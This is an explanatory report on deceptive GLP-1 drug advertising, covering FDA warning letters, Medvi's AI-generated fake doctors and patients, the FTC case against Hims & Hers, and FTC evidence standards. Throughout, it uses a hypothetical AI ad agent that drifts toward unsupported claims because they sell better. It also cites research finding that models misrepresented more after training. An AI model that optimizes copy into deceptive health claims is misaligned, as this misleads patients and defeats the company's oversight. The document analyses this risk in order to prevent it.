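The FDA has acted against many more sellers, usually over a few sentences and a picture. It began a crackdown on misleading drug advertising in September 2025 and sent letters that month to telehealth companies including Hims & Hers. Another 30 sellers received letters dated February 20, 2026, and the agency published 25 more letters on June 16. When it announced the February letters, the FDA said it had sent thousands of letters to drug and telehealth companies in six months, more than in the entire preceding decade.

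In each letter, the FDA gives the web address it reviewed and the month of the review, quotes the claims it objects to, and concludes that they make the seller's compounded drugs misbranded. It relies on section 502(bb), which covers the advertising of compounded drugs, and section 502(a), which covers drug labeling generally. Most of the drugs are semaglutide and tirzepatide, although Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies* also lists liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug.

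A misbranding charge can apply to companies other than the one that wrote the ad. The law prohibits sending misbranded drugs across state lines, or receiving them and delivering them to someone else. If Quillmere's agent wrote a misleading line about the semaglutide, the pharmacy that mixed and shipped it could also face a charge, even if it had never seen the ad.

The quoted claims fall into four types. The most direct is that the drug has FDA approval. *Medica Weight Loss* (2026), an FDA letter to a Florida seller, quotes the sentence "Tirzepatide is FDA-approved" and another saying that clinical studies and FDA approval support semaglutide's safety and effectiveness. These sentences would be acceptable in an encyclopedia article about Zepbound or Wegovy, but they appeared on a page selling compounded versions, so the FDA read them as claims about those versions, which it has never approved.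 Such sentences probably appear many times in a language model's training data, so the model could write one for Quillmere without inventing anything. A second model, asked only whether tirzepatide has FDA approval, would probably answer yes.

The second type of claim compares active ingredients. The FDA's *Join Josie* (2026) quotes "The same active ingredient found in the FDA-approved brand Wegovy," along with an identical line about Zepbound. The FDA's *FITISH* (2026), addressed to a seller in Texas, objects to a much milder claim, "Semaglutide is the active ingredient in ozempic," which mentions neither approval nor the seller's own product. The FDA concluded that both sellers' claims presented the compounded drug as approved or evaluated when it was neither. These letters offer little support for the idea that softening the comparison, or deleting "FDA-approved," would make it safe.

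Medica also claimed to get its drugs from an "FDA-approved pharmacy." The FDA answered that no such thing exists. The law does not provide for the agency to approve or license pharmacies or outsourcing facilities. An outsourcing facility can register with the FDA, but registration isn't approval of the facility or its drugs. The claim is false however good the pharmacy is, and it is probably the easiest of the four types to catch with a simple text search.

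The fourth is a picture of a vial or bottle with the seller's name on the label, which Join Josie, Medica and FITISH all displayed. Under a federal labeling rule, a company name that appears on a drug label without qualification represents that company as the sole manufacturer, and these companies don't make drugs. Labels on drugs that a pharmacist dispenses to a patient are exempt from part of this rule. The FDA addressed that possible defense in a footnote, citing its 1980 position that a pharmacy label that names a manufacturer must name the right one. It added that the pictured labels didn't show that the drugs were dispensed under the exemption.

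An image generator asked for an attractive picture of Quillmere's product would very likely put "Quillmere" on the vial, because product pictures usually show the brand name. Software that checked only the ad's words would miss this, even though the picture alone would be enough for a warning letter.

### From website review to letter

The FDA seems to review sites in batches. It reviewed Join Josie's site in December 2025 and dated its letter February 20, 2026. The FDA's *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026) and *Kin Meds* (2026) give the same two dates. The letters give only the month of the review, so the interval was between 51 and 81 days. The agency reviewed the Medica and FITISH sites in March and dated those letters June 8, 69 to 99 days later. The FDA (2026) also reviewed the site of another seller, OrderlyMeds, that March.

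The June letters took another eight days to publish. The February letters probably took a little longer, because the announcement describes six months of work since September.

These intervals are short for a government agency, but an ad account can change many times within one. If Quillmere's agent writes 40 new variants a day, it would produce between 2,040 and 3,240 between the December review and the February letter. The letter would quote two or three lines from a website as it stood in December. The public presumably saw the claims for even longer, but the FDA doesn't report when each one first appeared.

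The FDA also took its quotations from the sellers' websites, not from their ads on Facebook or Google. A website is easier to inspect because every visitor can see the same page, while each ad variant an agent produces may reach a few thousand people and disappear. The website can still affect the ads, because Google's tools draw on it when they write headlines.

A seller has 15 working days to answer a letter and must describe how it has addressed the violations and what it is doing to keep them from recurring. The FDA warns that its list of violations isn't complete. In the June letters, it also makes the seller responsible for finding the "root causes." For a company with a human copywriter, that might mean a new approval procedure. Deleting every Wegovy line the FDA quoted would not remove the cause at Quillmere, where an agent was modeling its next 40 ads on the ones that had sold best.

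### Medvi

The most prominent example of AI in GLP-1 advertising is Medvi, a Los Angeles telehealth seller founded by Matthew Gallagher. It had sales of $401 million in 2025, its first full year, according to Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees*, citing a New York Times profile of April 2, 2026. Its only employees are Gallagher and his brother, but it also uses contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. Two other firms handle the doctors, pharmacies and shipping. Gallagher told the Times he built the business with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway.

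Some of Medvi's marketing was fabricated. The technology site Futurism reported in May 2025 that the company's website showed AI-generated patients and before-and-after photos that had circulated online for years, with the faces changed. At least one doctor listed on the site said he had nothing to do with the company. Gallagher later acknowledged to the Times that the original site had used AI-generated photos and swapped faces. The Times reported that Medvi had stopped using fake before-and-after images, but Dupré disputes this in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*.

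Buntz (2026) reports in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* that a search for "medvi" in Meta's public ad library in April 2026 returned more than 5,000 active ads, many from the pages of doctors who apparently didn't exist. The page for "Dr. Robert Whitworth" listed its category as "Entertainment website" and gave a Montana address that doesn't seem to be real. Another supposed doctor went by "Professor Albust Dongledore." Business Insider traced others to an Angolan phone number and to a clothing store in the Republic of Congo. After its reporters questioned Gallagher, the number of active ads fell to about 2,800.

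Buntz also found several of these invented people repeating the same scripts. It isn't possible to tell from the ads whether the advertiser was testing which face sells best or wanted a lot of ads and had only one script.

Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising came through affiliates, outside marketers paid for each customer they bring in. He said the company's policy was to disclose when a doctor in an ad was an actor or AI, or not to use such portrayals, and that it worked to take down affiliates' ads that broke this rule. Medvi warned in fine print on its own site that people in ads "may be actors or AI portraying doctors." In a statement a few days later, the company said it had only recently become aware of ads with potentially AI-generated doctors and had now prohibited them. Buntz points out that Gallagher had already defended the practice on social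 media on April 3, comparing it to the use of stock photos.

An affiliate has the same incentive as Quillmere's agent. The affiliate earns money when someone buys and usually loses little if the ad was false. A seller with hundreds of affiliates is in effect running a large test of ad copy written by people, and may never see most of it. AI tools let each affiliate produce ads faster. Marketers already know that doctors help sell drugs, so affiliates using these tools could have produced Medvi's fake doctors without any agent having learned this.

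### Medvi's answer to the FDA

Medvi was one of the 30 sellers sent an FDA letter dated February 20. According to Buntz, the FDA objected to drug labels that made Medvi look like the compounder, and to claims that its drugs had the same active ingredients as the brand-name versions. Medvi replied in April that it had never received a letter from the FDA. It said the FDA had reviewed medvi.io, a site with outdated copy that belonged to an affiliate marketing agency, while its own site was medvi.org. Medvi also said it had made the affiliate remove the material and understood that the affiliate had answered the FDA.

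An affiliate may have run medvi.io, but there are reasons to doubt that this settles the matter. The FDA addressed its letter to "MEDVi, LLC" at a Delaware address and used the company's email address. When Futurism reported on medvi.io in May 2025, the site carried no notice that it belonged to an affiliate, and it directed questions to an address at medvi.org. Dupré asked Medvi who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site, and got no answer. She also found that in December 2025, the month of the FDA's review, the home page of the company's own site, medvi.org, showed the same Medvi-branded bottles, which were one of the two problems the agency had found on medvi.io. Archived copies suggest that Medvi removed them after the February letter.

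In April, Dupré found another page on medvi.org that still displayed a Medvi-branded bottle of tirzepatide tablets. Tirzepatide is approved only as an injection, and a physician she interviewed said that nobody had published human data showing that the tablets cause weight loss. In a class action filed in November 2025, a customer who bought such tablets through Medvi alleges that digestive enzymes destroy the drug before it reaches the bloodstream. The suit is against the telehealth firm OpenLoop and a pharmacy, not Medvi. If the allegation is right, the tablets wouldn't work at all, which would be far worse for buyers than a misleading comparison with Wegovy. Buntz and Dupré don't report this problem among the violations in the FDA's letter.

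Medvi faces a suit over affiliate marketing. In *James v. Medvi LLC*, filed in a federal court in California in March 2026, the plaintiff complains of spam with the subject line "This might be the easiest way to start Ozempic." According to Buntz, the email led to a Medvi page through a link with tracking codes. Sellers can use codes like these to credit a sale to the right affiliate, so they could also use them to see which messages bring in customers. The plaintiff seeks $1,000 per email on behalf of at least 100,000 people.

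Claims on some aggregator sites that the FTC has sued Medvi are best treated as unconfirmed. A summary of Business Insider's investigation, *Medvi, the AI-powered telehealth company, is fueled by ads from doctors*, mentions requests for an FTC investigation, the FDA's warning and at least three lawsuits over alleged spam and deceptive marketing, but no suit by the FTC. Any consumer group can request an investigation, and a request doesn't mean that the agency has found anything.

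### The FTC's suit against Hims & Hers

The FTC sued Hims & Hers on July 29, 2026. *US FTC sues Hims & Hers for sending user health info* (Godoy, 2026) describes Hims & Hers as one of the largest telehealth companies in the weight-loss market. Utah joined the suit, as did California, represented by lawyers for Los Angeles County. In November, the FTC amended its complaint to add five more states (FTC, 2026). The company calls the claims "baseless," according to *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* (Hughes, 2026).

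Of the charges that the FTC announced against Hims & Hers in July, the ones closest to advertising concern the consultation. None concerns how well the drugs work or whether they are the same as Wegovy. In its ads and on its website, the company said that people could "connect" with a medical provider to determine whether they needed medication, and that they wouldn't have to pay unless a provider prescribed something. The FTC alleges that most customers never had a consultation. It says that soon after they filled out an intake form with their billing details, the company charged them for a prescription and enrolled them in a subscription without giving them a chance to review or approve the treatment. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent* (2026) describes the promotion as a "free consult."

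This matters even for the ad that seemed the safest of Quillmere's 40, "Ask a clinician whether compounded semaglutide suits you," which makes no claim about Wegovy, results or approval. If Quillmere's clinicians only read questionnaires and customers can't ask them anything, the ad describes a service that doesn't exist. Whether the ad is true depends on what happens after a customer clicks, so it can't be judged from its text alone. A change to the checkout page could make it deceptive even if its wording stayed the same.

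The FTC's other billing charges allege that the company didn't clearly tell customers when it would process their monthly refills, and that it hid the cancellation button behind an option to "add/remove items from order." These charges rest partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a federal law on online subscriptions. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) sees the complaint as an attempt to treat more subscription terms as material under ROSCA, which would require sellers to disclose them.

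The privacy charges are also relevant to marketing agents. Hims & Hers allegedly gave Meta, Snap and other companies lists of certain customers, and used tracking software that reported what visitors did on its website, despite promising to keep health information private. Advertisers use this type of tracking to learn which ads lead to sales. Quillmere's agent gets its sign-up counts from tracking code on a checkout page. On a site that sells an obesity drug, the fact that someone signed up is health information. If the FTC wins, a company with truthful ads could still break the law by sharing its conversion data with the wrong companies.

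The financial press reported in August 2025 that the FTC was looking into Hims & Hers' advertising and cancellation practices, according to Hagens Berman's *Hims & Hers (HIMS) Drops Amid Reported Details of FTC Investigation* (2025), a press release from a law firm seeking investors for a lawsuit. The FTC sued about 11 months later over practices, some of which began before 2023.

A private class action filed in federal court in Illinois in February 2026, *Donoho et al. v. Hims & Hers Health, Inc. and Hims, Inc*, challenges claims about the drugs themselves. The plaintiffs say the company falsely advertised its compounded semaglutide as having the same active ingredient as Ozempic and Wegovy. This argument seems more ambitious than the FDA's. In its letters, the FDA objected to what such a comparison implies about approval and didn't dispute the chemistry.

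### Did an agent write any of these claims?

None of these cases establishes that an optimizing agent, rather than a person, originated an unlawful claim. NextMed started its program in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the FTC attributes the fake testimonials to employees, relatives and hired individuals. In its letters to Join Josie, Medica and FITISH, the FDA doesn't mention who or what wrote the text, and it has no reason to ask because misbranding doesn't depend on intent.

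Medvi comes closest, because AI tools clearly made some of its images. But the face-swapped images began as photos that somebody had found online, and Gallagher has acknowledged using them, which looks like a human decision carried out with AI. The reports don't describe a system that used Medvi's sales figures to choose the next images or claims. Such a system may well have existed, at Medvi or one of its affiliates, but the evidence for it would be in private ad accounts.

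To show claim drift, an investigator would need the agent's original instructions, the variants from each round and the sales figures the agent used to choose among them. The FDA's reviews can't show this change over time because each one captures a website at a single time. A site full of false claims might have had them from the first day.

Similar claims across sellers are weak evidence that the sellers chose them through testing, because the similarity has other plausible explanations. Join Josie and Medvi used almost the same line about active ingredients. Both may have tested alternatives and found that it sold best, but a copywriter could also have taken it from a competitor's site. Some sellers also share vendors. The suit over the tirzepatide tablets alleges that at least a dozen nearly identical storefronts ran on OpenLoop's system, and a line written once for a shared template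 could appear on all of them.

In the example of 40 variants, the best seller was much more likely to be unsupported if the agent wrote several unsupported variants to begin with. The record makes it more plausible that an agent would start this way, which strengthens that part of the argument for drift. Dozens of GLP-1 sellers have published unsupported claims such as "same active ingredient as Wegovy," so a model that has learned from this market's advertising, or that looks at competitors' pages before writing, is likely to include several in its first batch. None of these cases includes the sales data that would show whether such claims sell better than honest ones.

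### Who caught the claims, and when

Customers were quickest to notice billing problems. They complained about NextMed's charges within the first year, and the FTC quotes a Hims & Hers customer who was charged before speaking to a doctor. FDA staff found the claims about approval by reading the websites, and journalists exposed Medvi's fake patients and doctors by looking up the people in the pictures. Nothing in these accounts indicates that an advertising platform or a seller's own review caught any of the claims first.

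Except where noted, the times in the table measure the period from the first dated sign of a problem to the first public or official action on it. The claims may have been running for much longer.

| Type of claim | Case | Who caught it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight loss with no records behind it | NextMed | FTC | Up to about 3½ years from the start of sales to the complaint |
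| Photos and testimonials from people who weren't customers | NextMed | FTC | Up to about 3½ years, as above |
| Monthly price that excluded the drug | NextMed | Customers, then the Better Business Bureau and the FTC | More than 2½ years from the Bureau's contact to the complaint |
| FDA approval of the drug | Medica | FDA | 10 to 14 weeks from review to letter |
| "FDA-approved pharmacy" | Medica | FDA | 10 to 14 weeks |
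| "Same active ingredient" and similar lines | Join Josie, Medvi, FITISH | FDA | 7 to 12 weeks for the first two, 10 to 14 for FITISH |
| Seller's name on the drug label | Join Josie, Medvi, Medica, FITISH | FDA | 7 to 12 weeks for the first two, 10 to 14 for the others |
| AI-made or altered patient photos | Medvi | Futurism | Start date unknown; reportedly still in use 11 months after the first report |
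| Apparently fake doctors | Medvi and its affiliates | Business Insider, Drug Discovery & Development | Start date unknown; many ads disappeared within days of reporters' questions |
| Consultation before any charge | Hims & Hers | Customers, then the FTC, Utah and Los Angeles County | About 11 months from reports of an investigation to the suit |

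## Identifying the claims in an advertisement and assembling the evidence

A reviewer could have stopped most of these claims before they ran. Review takes four steps: listing everything the ad claims, deciding how much evidence each claim needs, checking that the seller's evidence fits what the ad promises, and confirming that the seller had it before the ad appeared. FTC staff describe two steps, identifying the claims and then assessing the support for them, but it helps to check separately whether the evidence is too weak, about the wrong thing, or obtained too late.

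Suppose Quillmere's agent combines two of its best sellers into a new headline: "Our members lose 23% of their body weight with the same active ingredient as Wegovy." The picture shows a vial and a clinician in a white coat. Small gray type at the bottom reads "Individual results vary. Compounded drugs are not FDA-approved." Quillmere still has no record of its members' weights.

### Listing the claims

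An advertiser is responsible for what its ad leads reasonable people to believe, whether or not the words state it. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said it examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately." This overall message, usually called the net impression, also depends on the pictures, the layout and whatever the ad leaves out.

Quillmere's ad makes two express claims: that members lose 23% of their body weight, and that the drug has the same active ingredient as Wegovy. To find the implied claims, the reviewer has to forget what Quillmere meant and think about what a customer would conclude. A reasonable customer might well believe that:

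- Quillmere weighed its members, or it couldn't know the figure
- the drug caused the weight loss
- a new member can expect to lose about as much
- the drug is as safe and effective as Wegovy
- the FDA has approved it, or at least checked it.

Pictures can imply claims too. The FTC staff's 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance* gives the example of a weight-loss brochure showing doctors in white coats, microscopes and a stack of medical journals. The staff think the brochure probably implies clinical proof, even if the text doesn't mention any. Quillmere's single white coat is milder, but it makes the 23% look more like a medical finding.

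Under the test the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), an ad makes a claim if "at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers" would probably take that claim from it. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Quillmere therefore can't defend itself by showing that most readers understood the line about Wegovy correctly.

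The FTC doesn't hold sellers responsible for outlandish readings of an ad. Its standard example is the belief, which a few people might hold, that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It also generally ignores matters of taste and boasts that nobody takes seriously. "Feel like yourself again" would probably pass on its own, but a boast can make a specific false claim next to it more convincing.

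The reasonable consumer is a member of the audience the seller is trying to reach. Quillmere's audience wants to lose weight, and many of them have dieted without success. In a 1977 case, the FTC reasoned that the promise of losing weight without dieting is so attractive to such people that an ad can't play down the need to diet. According to the FTC's complaint, NextMed ran a search ad with the words "No Diet or Exercise Required," although Wegovy is approved for use with a reduced-calorie diet and more physical activity. Quillmere's headline doesn't mention diet, so the reviewer should add that omission to the list.

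The small print doesn't solve these problems. Many people read only the headline, and a disclosure works only if they notice it, understand it and come away with a correct belief. People who read "Individual results vary" still don't know what result to expect. FTC staff guidance includes the example of an ad in which a woman says she lost 16 pounds in eight weeks on a supplement. The staff would probably accept a prominent statement right beside her quote that people in a study lost an average of 5 pounds on the supplement and 1 pound on a placebo. Quillmere has no such figures to disclose.

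A claim counts legally only if it is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety, so everything on the list would probably qualify. The agent's own tests may also provide evidence of materiality. If they show that more people sign up when an ad mentions Wegovy, Quillmere would have trouble arguing that the comparison doesn't matter to consumers.

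The FTC can often identify implied claims by reading an ad, without a consumer survey, and courts defer to its findings. A company can still learn a lot by showing the ad to a dozen outsiders and asking what they now believe about the drug. A reviewer who has approved a hundred semaglutide ads and knows what compounding is may no longer notice what a newcomer would assume.

### Setting the level of evidence

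If an ad claims a certain level of proof, the seller must have it. The FTC stated this rule in its 1984 policy on substantiation, whose examples include "tests prove" and "studies show." If Quillmere's agent wrote "proven in two clinical trials," Quillmere would need two trials. "Clinically proven" doesn't specify the proof, so it requires enough evidence to convince scientists in the field.

An ad can break this rule even if the product works. One example in the FTC's guidance is a product advertised as based on Nobel Prize-winning research, when the prize was for an unrelated use of its active ingredient. The ad is deceptive even if the seller has other evidence that the product works.

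Advertisers need a reasonable basis even for claims that mention no proof. How much evidence they need depends on factors from a 1972 FTC case about Pfizer's nonprescription treatment for minor burns and sunburn. The Pfizer factors are the kind of product, what the ad claims about it, how much a true claim would help buyers, how much a false one would harm them, what the evidence would cost to obtain, and how much evidence experts would think reasonable.

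Under most of these factors, Quillmere's ad needs strong evidence. The product is a drug, and a false claim could lead someone to give up a better treatment. Members can weigh themselves, but they can't tell how much of their weight loss came from the drug. The seller's best argument is that a small company could hardly afford a large trial. But expense doesn't excuse a claim with no support, and Quillmere could collect its members' weights cheaply.

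The FTC requires health claims to be supported by "competent and reliable scientific evidence." This means research that experts in the relevant condition have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. There must be enough of this research, of high enough quality, to show that the claim is true in light of all the relevant research, including studies with unfavorable results.

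FTC staff generally expect health claims to be supported by a randomized controlled trial, in which chance determines who gets the treatment and who goes into a comparison group. People who take a drug as part of a weight-loss program often start dieting at the same time, so their average weight loss doesn't show how much of it the drug caused. The comparison group shows how much similar people lose without the drug. Where possible, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is taking the drug.

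The staff don't accept testimonials, customer surveys or doctors' impressions as proof that a health product works. Animal and laboratory studies can support human research but not replace it. Observational studies may be enough if experts accept them and a trial isn't feasible. This exception wouldn't help a GLP-1 seller, because manufacturers have already run large trials of these drugs.

POM Wonderful, a company that sold pomegranate juice and supplements, shows how health claims can go wrong even with plenty of research. By 2010, it and its owners had spent more than $35 million on studies. The company advertised a 30% decrease in arterial plaque, based on a study in which ten patients drank the juice and nine didn't. It kept advertising that figure after two larger randomized studies, with 73 and 289 people, found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo drink. An AI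 agent searching the literature for persuasive claims might well pick the same study because it has the most impressive number.

POM also advertised that its juice slowed the rise of a blood marker in men treated for prostate cancer. That study had no comparison group, and its lead researcher noted that the marker often rises more slowly after such treatment anyway. Quillmere would have the same problem if it relied only on its members' weights.

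The FTC found 36 of POM's ads and other promotional items deceptive and ordered the company not to make any disease claim without two randomized trials. The D.C. Circuit upheld the findings and agreed that such claims needed at least one trial. It rejected the blanket requirement of two because a single large, well-run trial, backed by other research, might be conclusive. A seller with weaker evidence can still make a limited claim if it discloses the limits effectively. Calling a study "promising" or "preliminary" doesn't adequately disclose its limits, since readers tend to take those words as praise.

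Quillmere therefore needs different evidence for different parts of its headline. Its members' records could show how much they lost, and a randomized trial could show how much of that loss the drug caused.

### Matching the evidence to the product

A good study may not support the claims in a particular ad. The FTC's staff advise sellers to compare the dose, formulation, method of use, outcome and participants in a study with those in the ad. Quillmere might hope to rely on the manufacturers' trials, but the results of approved GLP-1 drugs vary. This table gives the averages from the FTC's complaint against NextMed.

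| Trial | Drug | Participants | Length | Average weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP 1 | Wegovy (semaglutide) | Adults with obesity or excess weight, without diabetes | 68 weeks | 33.7 lb |
| SURMOUNT-1 | Tirzepatide, highest dose | Adults with obesity or excess weight, without diabetes | 72 weeks | 52 lb |
| SUSTAIN FORTE | Ozempic (semaglutide) | Adults with type 2 diabetes | 40 weeks | 15.2 lb |
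| SUSTAIN 7 | Ozempic (semaglutide) | Adults with type 2 diabetes | 40 weeks | 12.8 lb |

Wegovy and Ozempic have the same active ingredient and manufacturer, but people lost more than twice as much weight in STEP 1, the Wegovy trial, as in either Ozempic trial. STEP 1 used a higher dose, ran longer, and enrolled people without diabetes. The table can't show how much each difference contributed, but it shows that the active ingredient alone is a poor guide to how much weight people will lose.

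In STEP 1, the treatment group lost an average of 15%, compared with about 2% in the placebo group, which received the same advice on diet and exercise. In SURMOUNT-1, the average loss among everyone assigned to the highest dose was about 21%. It was 22.5% in an analysis that estimated the effect of staying on the drug. Only the 22.5% average rounds to 23%, and it is for tirzepatide, which Quillmere's ad isn't selling.

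NextMed may have taken its 23% from the same place. Its website said that the average member started at 230 pounds and "can lose 53 pounds at 23% weight loss." Since 23% of 230 is 52.9, the 53 pounds seems to have been calculated from the percentage. NextMed also promised losses of 15% to 23%, or 35 to 52 pounds, in a chart on the site, which is close to the range between the STEP 1 and SURMOUNT-1 results. The company had the starting weights customers entered on a form, but no systematic record of their later weights. It seems to have presented trial results for approved drugs as its own members' results.

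Even if Quillmere corrects the figure to 15%, the trial still tested Wegovy, and Quillmere's drug may have a different formula, a lower dose or an added vitamin. The compounded drug might work just as well, but STEP 1 doesn't establish that. The maker of a generic drug fills this gap by showing the FDA that the body absorbs the drug like the original and that the factory can make it consistently, but compounders don't have to show either.

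The limits on copying approved drugs make this harder now that the shortages have ended and the limits are back in force. The more closely Quillmere's drug resembles Wegovy, the harder it is to justify making, but if the drug differs substantially, Wegovy's trials are weaker evidence of how well it works.

Quillmere's members also differ from the people in the trial. Many will probably stop paying long before 68 weeks, and members may get less help with diet and exercise. If 200 of 1,000 members stay for the full period and lose an average of 15%, and the other 800 leave early after losing an average of 4%, the average for all members is 6.2%. If Quillmere recorded only the people who stayed, it could report 15% without inventing any data, but "our members lose 15%" would badly mislead a new customer about what to expect.

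### Dating the file

The evidence must exist before the ad runs. Under the FTC's 1984 policy, making an objective claim without a reasonable basis is itself a violation, so the seller can't undo it by finding support afterward. If Quillmere published its headline in March and in June finished a sound study confirming it, the ads it ran from March to June would still be unlawful.

The FTC may still consider a later study when it decides whether a case is worth bringing or how broad an order should be. It may also use the study to judge whether the seller's original evidence was adequate. But it won't wait while a company gathers proof it should already have had. If the charge is that a claim was false, the date of the evidence doesn't matter.

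For each claim, the reviewer needs to record the exact wording, the evidence, the date Quillmere obtained it and the date the ad first appeared. A test on real customers counts as an appearance, even if the agent drops the variant an hour later. The reviewer also needs to update the file when new research comes out. POM had a favorable study when it began advertising the 30% figure, but it didn't change its ads when the larger studies contradicted that result.

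The FTC also expects a seller to rely on its evidence, not just possess it. An agent that writes claims because they sell may not do this. Suppose Quillmere had a suitable study on file, but neither the agent nor any employee consulted it before the headline ran. The FTC could argue that Quillmere hadn't relied on the study. A company can avoid this argument by linking each claim to its evidence before the ad runs.

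The completed review of the headline might look like this:

| Claim | Express or implied | Evidence needed | What Quillmere has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members lose 23% on average | Express | Weights over time for a fair sample of members, including those who left | Nothing |
| The drug causes this loss | Implied | A randomized trial of this drug, or of one shown to be equivalent | STEP 1, which found a smaller loss with Wegovy |
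| A new member can expect the same | Implied | Typical results for similar customers over a stated period | Nothing |
| The drug contains semaglutide, as Wegovy does | Express | The pharmacy's ingredient and testing records | Possibly adequate records, if it asks for them |
| The drug is as safe and effective as Wegovy | Implied | Research comparing the two products | Nothing |
| The FDA has approved or evaluated the drug | Implied | None would help, because the claim is false | Nothing |

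Only the claim about the ingredient has a realistic chance of passing, and even that one creates problems when it appears next to the others. The headline has to be removed. If Quillmere began tracking its members, it could eventually advertise an honest average, along with the period and the number of people it covers, though that average would probably be much less impressive than 23%.

### The evidence standard in the NextMed order

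The order that settled the NextMed case uses looser language than the guidance. For claims about average or typical results, it requires "competent and reliable evidence," without the word "scientific." That evidence can include tests, studies and "other evidence based on the expertise of professionals." Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the work objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The definition doesn't mention randomized trials. Kelley Drye called this a potential "silver lining" for the industry and a return to a more flexible standard.

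Earlier orders were often stricter, but they varied. The D.C. Circuit reviewed several in its POM decision. Settlements with Dannon and Nestlé's healthcare nutrition business in 2011, and with L'Occitane in 2014, required two randomized trials for certain claims. An order against Reebok in 2011 required one. Orders against Unither Pharma in 2003 and Tropicana in 2005 required competent and reliable scientific evidence without specifying a trial. After the court's changes, POM's order required one trial for disease claims.

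The main argument for requiring trials is that weaker studies can't reliably separate a product's effect from everything else that changes in people's lives. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the FTC in the POM case, argued that the agency's approach protects people from false disease claims and still lets companies draw on developing science. A fixed requirement is also easier to enforce, because it is usually clear whether a seller has a randomized trial, but experts can argue for years over what their profession generally accepts.

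Critics reply that a fixed rule can suppress useful information. The Washington Legal Foundation (2015), which favors limits on regulation, read the POM decision as recognizing that studies short of a randomized trial can have considerable value, and it expected courts to resist demands for trials to support general health and nutrition claims. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* criticizes the 2022 guidance for treating randomized trials as the only acceptable evidence. That criticism is slightly overstated, because the guidance isn't legally binding and the staff allow an exception when trials aren't feasible. But the exception is narrow, and few companies would want to test it in court.

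The choice of standard made no difference to NextMed's 53-pound claim, which had no data behind it. The order's wording also makes some sense for average results, because a company's own records are better evidence of what its members lost than a trial on other people. The order separately prohibits NextMed from misrepresenting how well a product works. But the phrase "other evidence" could let a company defend a poor analysis, such as one that leaves out everybody who quit. The order doesn't bind Quillmere, and the headline makes a claim about the drug's effect as well as members' results, so Quillmere's reviewer should still ask for trial evidence of that effect.

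### The dispute over "same active ingredient"

Sellers have a serious argument for mentioning Wegovy. Most customers know the brand better than the word "semaglutide," so the comparison quickly tells them what kind of drug they would be getting. The argument for compounding based on price and access also applies, since a customer who can't afford Wegovy and never hears of a cheaper option may go without treatment.

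The First Amendment supports this argument because it protects truthful advertising of lawful products. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on advertising particular compounded drugs. In the POM case, the D.C. Circuit rejected the two-trial rule partly because the rule could keep useful, truthful information from consumers. A seller could argue that the FDA should require a clear disclosure instead of objecting to a true statement about chemistry.

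The main reply is that the statement is true of one component, but customers are buying the whole drug. They value Wegovy because it went through large trials and an FDA review, and the comparison suggests that the compounded drug has similar support. The FTC's staff make the same point about a sports drink with a "clinically tested ingredient." They think the phrase implies both that the tests showed a benefit and that the drink itself will provide it. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so the sellers' constitutional argument works only if the ad as a whole isn't misleading.

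The FDA took this view in September 2025, when it sent more than 50 letters to compounders and manufacturers of GLP-1 drugs. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Sends Warning Letters to More Than 50 GLP-1 Compounders and Manufacturers* (2025), the agency objected to statements that compounded products were "generic" versions with the same active ingredient and equivalent safety and effectiveness. JURIST's *US FDA issues warning letters to drug companies alleging misleading advertisements* (2025) reports that the FDA also disputed the phrase "clinically proven ingredients." Hims & Hers responded that its website and customer materials already said that the FDA does not approve or evaluate compounded treatments (Fortune, 2025).

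Whether such a notice is enough depends partly on where it appears and what it explains. A line at the bottom of a page does little for someone who has already read the headline. Even a prominent "not FDA-approved" might leave customers thinking that the drug is identical to Wegovy and lacks only paperwork. Explaining that nobody has tested whether this version works as well might correct that impression, but it would take up much of a short ad and probably reduce sales.

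Quillmere doesn't need the comparison to give customers access to the drug. It could advertise "compounded semaglutide," the full monthly price and the fact that the FDA hasn't reviewed the drug. Some customers wouldn't recognize the name, which is a real drawback, but they could still find the product and ask a clinician about it.

Quillmere's headline is an easy case because it pairs the Wegovy comparison with a weight-loss figure that neither Wegovy's main trial nor Quillmere's own records support. The sellers' argument is much stronger for a plain statement like the one on FITISH's website, that semaglutide is the active ingredient in Ozempic. If a seller put that statement beside a clear and complete disclosure, a court might well decide that the FDA had gone too far.

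## Limiting the agent and checking its copy before release

Carefully reviewing one headline can take an hour, and Quillmere's agent writes 40 ads a day, so the company needs faster checks that stop most bad claims before anyone has to read them. It could instruct the agent to be truthful, change its goal, restrict it to approved statements, run its copy through an automated checker, and have staff review whatever is left. Each of these measures misses some claims, and nearly all of them can miss "same active ingredient as Wegovy."

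### Instructions and objectives

The easiest check is an instruction in the agent's brief, such as "Make only claims that our evidence supports." This probably prevents some bad claims, but in El and Zou's experiments, misrepresentation rose after training even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. If an instruction cut the number of unsupported variants from four to one in the earlier 40-variant example, the remaining one would still be the best seller 23% of the time.

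An instruction also gives the agent no new facts. An agent that tries to be truthful can still write "Tirzepatide is FDA-approved," because that is true of Zepbound. Even when given the right document, models sometimes add things that aren't in it. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarize a source. The latest models from four leading developers hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries. A narrow instruction, such as "Never mention Wegovy and never state an amount of weight loss," is probably more useful than a general one, because it leaves less to the agent's judgment and a simple word search can show whether the agent obeyed.

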